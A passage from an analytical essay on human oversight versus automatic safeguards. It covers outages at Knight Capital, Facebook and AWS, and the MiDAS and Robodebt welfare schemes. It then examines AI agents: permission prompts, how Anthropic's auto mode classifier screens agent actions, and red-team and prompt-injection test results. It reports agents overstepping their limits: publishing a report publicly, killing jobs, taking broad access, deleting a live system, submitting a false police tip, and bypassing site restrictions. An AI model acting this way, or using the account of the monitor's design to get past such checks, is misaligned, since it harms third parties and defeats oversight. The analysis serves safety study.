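The technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so incoming orders began to activate Power Peg on those servers too. The defect was in the older code underneath, but undoing the latest update is a sensible first response when a system misbehaves just after one.

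This example supports distrust of people's attempts to correct a system, but not of their ability to disconnect it. Removing the code would work only if the technicians had diagnosed the fault correctly, whereas disconnecting SMARS from the market would have worked whatever the fault was. A needless disconnection would have annoyed customers and lost Knight some business, but the accident cost it about $10 million a minute on average. According to the SEC, Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

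An automatic stop would have been better still. The holding account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second and $100 million in about 40 seconds, though the real rate must have varied. A limit set too low might have interrupted normal trading on other days, but even a high one would have prevented most of the loss. One of Knight's trading groups already used programs that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

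Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

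### Facebook's engineers lose their tools

On 4 October 2021 Facebook and its other apps went offline worldwide. The outage lasted more than seven hours, according to ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis*. The harm built up more slowly than it does when a trading program fails, and a skilled network team was available throughout, but getting to the equipment delayed them.

Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance. A command meant to measure the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the private network linking its data centers, disconnected the entire backbone instead. Facebook had an audit tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one. The company later declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the tool, so outsiders do not know what the command or the bug was.

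A second automatic response then made the outage worse. Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Facebook ran its own DNS servers in many smaller facilities, and each facility advertised to the rest of the internet how to reach it. If a DNS server could not contact the data centers, it withdrew its advertisement.

That is a sensible fallback for one facility with a broken connection, because users can go to another. But when the whole backbone went down, every facility lost contact and withdrew at once. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could find them. The fallback Baidu chose for its taxis in Wuhan had the same weakness.

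The engineers could not reach the data centers over the normal network, and their separate emergency connection was down too. Many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had also stopped working because they depended on DNS. CircleID's *Numerous lessons we can learn from the Facebook outage and its mistakes* (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News, "Everyone is just sort of standing around."

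Facebook had to send people to the data centers. The buildings were hard to get into, and the company had designed the routers to be hard to change, even for someone standing next to them. These precautions were meant to stop intruders, as the Germanwings cockpit door was meant to stop hijackers, but they also slowed down the people who had come to help.

After the engineers restored the backbone, they could not switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. The engineers had never practiced losing the backbone, but they had practiced this kind of recovery in "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately takes a data center or a whole region offline. They were therefore able to bring the load back gradually and without another major failure.

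Facebook concluded that its security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable, since a company of its size has to defend itself every day and seldom loses its whole network. But the security measures do not explain why the emergency connection failed along with the main one. If both failures had the same cause, the company could have made the emergency connection more independent of the main network without making it easier for an intruder to use.

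The case offers evidence against both sides of the argument about removing people. A mistaken command started it, which suggests that engineers should have less power over the network. But Facebook already had an automatic check to screen commands before they reached the network, and the check failed because its designers had made an error. After that, only people could repair the damage.

### An empty address at Amazon

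Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 also involved DNS, but this time automatic programs caused the first failure without anyone giving a bad command. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the address of DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on, disappeared in its Northern Virginia region.

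DynamoDB runs on a large and changing collection of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a plan for how to direct traffic among them, and programs called DNS Enactors put the plans into effect. Amazon runs three Enactors independently, so that the service can keep going if one fails. The fault arose from an unlucky sequence between two of them. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

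1. The first Enactor checks that its plan, number 100, is newer than the one in use, and starts updating a list of addresses. It runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans, and the second Enactor quickly applies number 120 to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main address. It relies on the check it made at the start, which is now out of date, and replaces plan 120 with plan 100.
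4. The second Enactor cleans up by deleting very old plans, including number 100, which is now the one in use.
5. The main address points to nothing, and the system is left in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor can install another plan.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. On Ariane 5, the backup failed because it had the same fault as the main unit. Here each Enactor could work correctly alone, and the fault existed only because there was more than one, so testing each Enactor separately would probably never have revealed it.

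The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later. By 1:15 a.m. they had made temporary repairs that brought back some of their own tools. By 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the DNS information by hand, which the automation could not have done.

Restoring the database then set off another failure. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a short-term lease on each server before it can start new virtual machines there. Many of the leases had expired during the outage, and renewing them all took so long that renewals timed out before they finished and had to go back in the queue. The queue therefore kept refilling, unlike the backlog facing Waymo's agents in San Francisco, which they could have cleared once new requests slowed down.

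Amazon had no recovery procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several remedies, its engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the machines. The leases were back by 5:28.

Later that morning, an automatic safeguard began removing healthy machines from service. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, stop using any machine that fails a health check. New machines were failing only because their network settings had not arrived yet. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again in the afternoon, when the other systems had recovered.

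The operators at Three Mile Island had also turned down an automatic safeguard, with terrible results. Amazon's engineers had better information about what the safeguard was doing, more time, and an action they could easily reverse, but they still needed almost three hours to decide on it or carry it out. Amazon wrote this account itself and may have been lenient toward its staff, but it admits to the missing procedure and the failed remedies.

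For almost three hours, customers also could not open or update support cases. Amazon had moved its support center to another region as planned, and had designed it to bypass the account-information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, which the bypass was not designed to handle, and the support center blocked legitimate customers.

Most services were back to normal by 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the address disappeared. Amazon then turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to put a hard limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove automatically, much as Airbus puts hard limits on what pilots can do.

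### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In trading and cloud computing, the people who suffer the loss usually find out right away, but someone accused of benefit fraud may not learn of the accusation until the government tries to collect the money.

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, 93 percent of the fraud findings turned out to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93 percent figure was for cases the computer had decided.

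In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave a lower figure in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It was reviewing about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015, and had reversed about 47.5 percent of those it had reached that year. The gap is so large that the two reviews probably covered different kinds of cases. But even the lower figure means that the agency's fraud accusations had been wrong about half the time.

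According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, one cause of the errors was a fault in importing data, which led the system to often accuse people without all the information it needed. The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight and falsely accused at least 20,000 people. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

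The accused had a right to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. Innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so that figure alone could overstate the system's error rate. But the later state review found almost the same error rate, which suggests that many people who never appealed were innocent too.

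Many of them did not appeal because the agency had not properly notified them. In April 2016 the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give adequate notice to people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing them. The time to notice is the first term in the inequality for recourse. Even a fair appeals process cannot help someone who learns of the accusation after the deadline to appeal.

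In the fall of 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the computer's findings. Employees doing this earlier could have caught many of the errors, but only if they had looked for the missing information rather than just confirming that the computer had followed its rules.

### How Robodebt invented a debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly underreported their income. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal (overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

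Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each two-week period. The tax office held only the total that an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a full financial year. When that total did not match what the person had reported and the person did not explain the difference, the scheme divided it evenly among the two-week periods it covered and treated the result as real earnings.

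Priya, an invented student, works for 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and earns $1,600 in each. She studies for the other 13, earns nothing, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight, which is simpler than the real rules. Her employer reports $20,800 for the year, and the scheme divides it by 26 to get $800 a fortnight.

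| Each fortnight of study | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $350 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $4,550. A 10 percent penalty raises the bill to $5,005, although Priya reported everything correctly and owes nothing. By the same logic she could have claimed $150 for each fortnight she worked, but the scheme checked only for overpayments.

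If her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, averaging would not have harmed her. But employers were allowed to report only the financial year. Students were especially likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

Priya could in theory clear this up by sending in her payslips. But the department asked for records going back as much as five years, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. The letters left out the responsible team's phone number, which the commission found was a deliberate choice to push people online. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. Some people who had moved never got the first letter and first heard of the debt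 from a debt collector.

### What the officials chose

Some of Robodebt's errors were software faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. But the income averaging worked as its designers intended, and officials had made the choices that caused most of the harm.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records only prompted an investigation. An officer looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The department did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. From September 2016 it sent about 20,000 notices a week. The package of measures that included the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

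AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts during the online phase. That was a serious loss, but putting a person back would not have been enough, because staff in the department's 2015 manual version still relied on the tax data if nobody replied. The old investigations were better mainly because the officer had to get evidence from the employer before raising a debt.

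In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people had made contact, so officials could have predicted that the system would use averaging for most of the rest. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online process.

Government lawyers also warned officials in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The March 2015 proposal to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

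The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers then cited the report against their critics. An outside review can therefore do harm if the people running the system control what the reviewer sees.

Some people appealed, and tribunal members ruled in a number of cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore. Such appeals are a weak remedy for a common-cause failure because each one corrects a single result but not the underlying fault, so everyone else affected has to discover and prove the same error separately.

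Outside lawyers drafted another warning in August 2018, but the government never had them finish it. The government sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General confirmed that averaging could not establish a debt by itself. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts on that basis. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled $1.751 billion in debts.

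The refunds repaired only part of the damage. The commission described families who received demands at Christmas and could barely make ends meet, and newspapers had reported a young man's suicide by early 2017. The department could have switched the scheme off then, but for nearly three more years the people who could change its rules chose not to. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission as calling the system "extremely rigid", since its rules would stay in place until people changed them.

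### Who could have stepped in

| Case | Who could have helped | What they lacked | A useful automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Technicians and senior staff | A clear alert and instructions on when to disconnect | Block orders once positions pass a limit |
| Facebook | Network engineers | Working tools and a quick way in | A working audit tool |
| Amazon | Service engineers | Some of their tools, and later a recovery procedure | Refuse to delete a plan that is in use |
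| MiDAS | Agency staff and the accused | A part in the decision, and proper notice | Hold each accusation until someone checks it |
| Robodebt | Investigators, lawyers and tribunal members | Power to change the rule | Refuse to raise a debt from averaged income alone |

Knight is the clearest case for replacing a person with an automatic stop. The danger showed up in one number that grew by millions of dollars a second, and a false alarm would have done little damage. Exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves, for similar reasons.

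Automatic stops are less attractive when people need the service to keep running. Facebook's DNS servers and Amazon's load balancers each had an automatic stop that took working equipment offline because of a problem elsewhere. An automatic check before the first mistake would have helped, but only if somebody had foreseen the mistake. Once the failures had spread, people were much better than automation at recovering from them, because they could try a fix, watch the result and try another.

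Welfare systems need both an automatic pause and a person to investigate. A computer could, for example, suspend new fraud findings if more than 10 of the first 50 appeals succeeded. This rule would almost never trigger a pause if only one appeal in 20 succeeded, but it would almost certainly trigger one at Michigan's rate. It would not work if people never got a notice, since they would not appeal and the count would stay low. A person would also still have to find out what had gone wrong. But a pause would do little harm, because a debt that is already several years old can usually wait another month.

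None of these stops helps if the people in charge want the system to keep running. The department behind Robodebt could have removed an automatic stop as easily as it disregarded the tribunal's rulings. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommended a clear path to review, a general bar on collecting a debt while someone disputes it, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

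A legal right to review by a person may still achieve little. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that Australia has not acted on the commission's proposals for automated decisions. It describes newer welfare assessments in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, which the system again decides. If that is right, a successful appeal can correct a wrong answer on the form, but someone who objects to the rule will have the same rule applied again.

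## AI agents and the replacement of human approval by automatic checks

After false findings of fraud, Michigan's unemployment agency had employees double-check the computer's work. Some companies that build AI agents are instead reducing human checks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have its programming agent ask a person before nearly every consequential action, but now another AI model does most of that checking. Amazon's security engineers also doubt that people can keep paying attention while approving one action after another.

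### Permission prompts and how people escape them

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before an AI agent takes it. To fix a bug, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may need to read several files, change two of them, install a missing library and run some tests. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before each command or file change, showed the user what it was about to do, and waited for a yes or no.

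Users who must approve every important action an agent takes may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, so they may have less control than the requirement suggests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of the prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 percent. Anthropic thinks the high rate means many users click without reading. The rate alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them.

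By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without prompting them for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The software company Gusto told Anthropic that tiredness with the prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Without an automatic check, these users would often have had no check at all.

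### Brandwine's argument

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued against repeated human approvals in comments to the technology news site The Register. He said people start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", as quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

Brandwine compares the approver to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, responds to fewer after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency. Safety specialists call this the normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. A permission prompt is a particularly bad alarm because it goes off whether or not anything is wrong, and a larger share of prompts are false alarms as the agent gets better.

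Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. That person remains responsible for what the agent does, even if they didn't approve each step. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, every agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system narrows those permissions to suit the task.

Accountability gives people a reason to be careful about what they let an agent access, but it can't stop a deletion that is already under way. It could also turn the person named in the logs into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. That risk is greater if somebody else chose the agent's permissions.

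Amazon's cloud business, AWS, still wants people to approve some actions. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls for a person to make the final decision when an agent could change valuable live data, move money or send sensitive information outside the organization. It warns that when people must approve everything, approval becomes a reflex and reviewers are left "in a position to fail". The more detailed *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read data without approval but requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Reviewers should see the agent's reasons and the likely consequences, and if nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

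AWS proposes giving an agent more freedom one type of task at a time. A company would record what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened next. If the record stays good, the company can move from approving the agent's actions in advance to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually to no routine review. It can bring the reviewers back if things go wrong.

The weak point in that record is the reviewers' agreement with the agent. Reviewers who click yes by reflex will agree almost every time, and their agreement will look like evidence that the agent deserves more freedom. The company would have to rely on the results of the agent's actions, which can take a long time to become known. In Michigan, the fraud findings looked fine to the agency for nearly two years.

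Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described a move to cyber defense that AI leads and people oversee. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for building a company's accumulated judgment into AI systems that keep learning, rather than putting a human checkpoint at every step. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of development and warned that merely having a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

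CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) presents these views as a consensus. The companies seem to agree that people shouldn't approve every step, but their statements don't specify what oversight would involve. It could mean watching an agent live, ready to shut it down, or reading its log the next morning.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's replacement for most permission prompts is called auto mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps. Large corporate customers could still choose. Combining Anthropic's technical description with the August announcement, an action goes through these steps:

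1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the action only reads or searches files, or edits a file inside the project, it goes ahead. The user's own rules can also let an action through, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to allow almost everything.
3. Any other action goes to a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It makes a quick first decision and leans toward blocking.
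4. If the first decision is to block, the classifier looks again and reasons through how dangerous the action is and whether the user authorized it.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running where it has no way to ask anyone, it shuts down.

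The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow a command it should block. A separate filter checks web pages and files for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker has hidden there to redirect the agent.

The second check makes auto mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted.

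| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both decisions | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might then try to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to guess whether "clean up" included that. The user already knows, so an approval prompt would let the better-informed party decide, provided the user read it.

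AWS recommends a different design, in which fixed rules make the final decision. It advises against relying on a language model to judge an action's risk if the model has been exposed to the same untrusted material as the request. Anthropic partly addresses this risk by keeping the contents of files and web pages away from its classifier. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, but they can't determine whether a user who asked for a tidier folder wanted the old drafts deleted.

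Auto mode has some rules of this kind. For instance, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a company's secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send them can still do so, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. In another, the agent was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of computing work, along with training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. In the third, the request was for read-only access to billing records, but the agent chose a role with full control over the account. These examples illustrate the check's purpose, but Anthropic was announcing a product and had reason to choose favorable ones.

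### One dangerous command

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on programming tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

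Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had required both the person and the classifier to approve each action, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person's approval would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but someone would have had to answer every prompt in every session.

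The person adds so little partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have stopped about 16 if they had done as well on those as they did overall. In the rule for when overrides are worthwhile, *d*, the chance of a rescue, is therefore only about 0.05.

In auto mode, the agent can ask the user to permit something the classifier has blocked. Letting people release blocked actions could do more harm than leaving people out. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. However, they saw no warning, and would presumably have looked harder if they had known that a check had flagged the command.

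The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This supports Brandwine's claim that people get worse, but not his claim that they do a good job to begin with, since they approved most of the dangerous commands even near the start. Tiredness therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the people and the classifier, and giving reviewers more breaks would not close it.

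### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if agents can run for hours without interruption. It reports that its business-plan customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Still, it used an outside vendor and published enough of the counts for anyone to reconstruct the table, including the 116 commands its classifier missed.

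The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A programmer whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful than usual. These two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of what an experienced engineer would catch on a live system. Even so, such an engineer would have to catch more than six times as much as the average tester to match the classifier.

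The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The best available figure for false alarms is the 0.4 percent from Anthropic's earlier test. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would stop 89 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so about four in five blocks would be mistakes. The classifier is still worth having, because a mistaken block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, while a missed command might delete a company's records.

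Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using sessions from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how clearly the user had asked for that harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

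This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups probably differed in experience and in the kind of work they did. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. To take invented numbers, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the percentages Anthropic published would mean serious harm in about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse. Comparing the two modes across all sessions requires knowing the share of sessions flagged in each.

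Two outside firms tested how well auto mode resists attacks. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the gain did not come only from fitting the classifier to known attacks.

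In the other test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the models already resisted nearly every attack without them. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, are more informative about the effect of automatic checks. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time when the model had full access, and about 6 percent when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. An automatic check can evidently help a good deal when the agent is easier to mislead, although Anthropic paid for this comparison and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

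### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

Claude Code can also show the user a plan for the whole job before starting. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission prompts. Users who routinely approve single commands are apparently willing to stop and object when the agent shows them something worth reading.

The difference may have little to do with safety. A user can reject a plan because it puts a button in the wrong place, but seldom has a reason to reject a command that runs the tests. So far, the 39 percent figure shows only that people engage with plans, not that plans make them better at catching danger. A researcher could test that by hiding the same dangerous step in a plan for one group of testers and in a single prompt for another.

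Anthropic tested only one form of human approval, in which a person answered a short prompt about a single command, one of a long series. The results are weak evidence about how well a reviewer would do with three decisions a week, each with an explanation and enough time to think. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tends to worsen performance when the AI is better than the person, but most of its experiments also had people judge one item after another.

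Anthropic recommends that users still review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. It was franker in an earlier description, where it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt. Auto mode improves on the review that most people actually do, but a company that could be ruined by a few actions should arrange better review than most people do.

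### Amazon's outages

Amazon has recently had both kinds of failure. An agent acted without anyone checking it, and a person accepted an AI tool's bad advice.

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, went down in one region. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent. One of the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention". Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the agent tore down part of a live system to rebuild it. Brandwine later described the same pattern in general terms, saying that an agent told to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it.

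Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the event extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also announced new safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

Both explanations can be true, because the damage required both overly broad permissions and an agent that chose a drastic fix. If the cause was user error, Amazon needs tighter permissions, but if it was the agent's choice, Amazon also needs a check on what agents choose. The new peer reviews help in either case, so they were more useful than Amazon's statement.

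In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a week. One, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for about six hours. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in that incident and another 120,000 in one three days earlier, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

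According to the Financial Times, as retold in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal Amazon document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company adds that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

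If Amazon is right, there was a person in the loop, but the engineer accepted the AI's wrong advice and passed the error on to the website. The physicians who used CORA behaved similarly when they thought a source supported its wrong answer. The case therefore suggests that having a person make the final decision is not enough to make an AI tool safe. A second check by someone who had not already accepted the advice might have helped.

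Amazon's response is also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers will now need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI help. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* presents these reviews as fact and describes them as putting humans back in the loop. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

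Other reports, based on internal documents, describe a 90-day "reset" for about 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automatic checks before engineers can change them. These accounts may be consistent, because Amazon could have tightened the rules for every change to a critical system without creating a rule about AI. That would also be the better policy, because an outage does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

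These reviews have some advantages over permission prompts. The reviewer is a second person, sees a finished change rather than one command, and handles far fewer requests. At Knight Capital, nobody checked the technician's work, and a colleague who looked over all eight servers could have prevented the loss. But a senior engineer who has to approve every change from a large team could end up clicking yes as quickly as Anthropic's testers did. To find out whether its reviews are worthwhile, Amazon would need to count the bad changes that reviewers stop and the good ones they delay.

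The reviews also need people, and Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn, whose business is helping companies cut their AWS bills, complains that Amazon is removing engineers, pressing the rest to use AI, and then blaming them for not supervising it properly. The layoffs don't show that Amazon is short of reviewers, because they covered many kinds of jobs and, Roytburg reports, the October round fell mostly on middle managers. Quinn's complaint about blame has better support, since Amazon names a user's error as the cause in both of its statements while also describing a system that let one user's error have too large an effect.

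### A false tip in Philadelphia

The actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 were less destructive than deleting a database, but they affected people unconnected to the company. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

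Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage to the investigation. The police still called the delay unacceptable and said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

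In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude models had also worked around restrictions on other websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

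Agents submit forms all the time, and this submission was harmful because of the website. A check that looks for deleted files and stolen passwords could easily let it through. AWS's guidance would have required stricter approval for this type of action, because it was a message to an outsider. But the results from Anthropic's testers suggest that a person approving forms on hundreds of random pages might well have approved this one too.

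Cutting off the live web is a cruder remedy but probably a better one for these tests, because it is a hard limit that works even if nobody notices a problem. However, it makes the tests less realistic, and customers who want an agent to fill in online forms can't use it.

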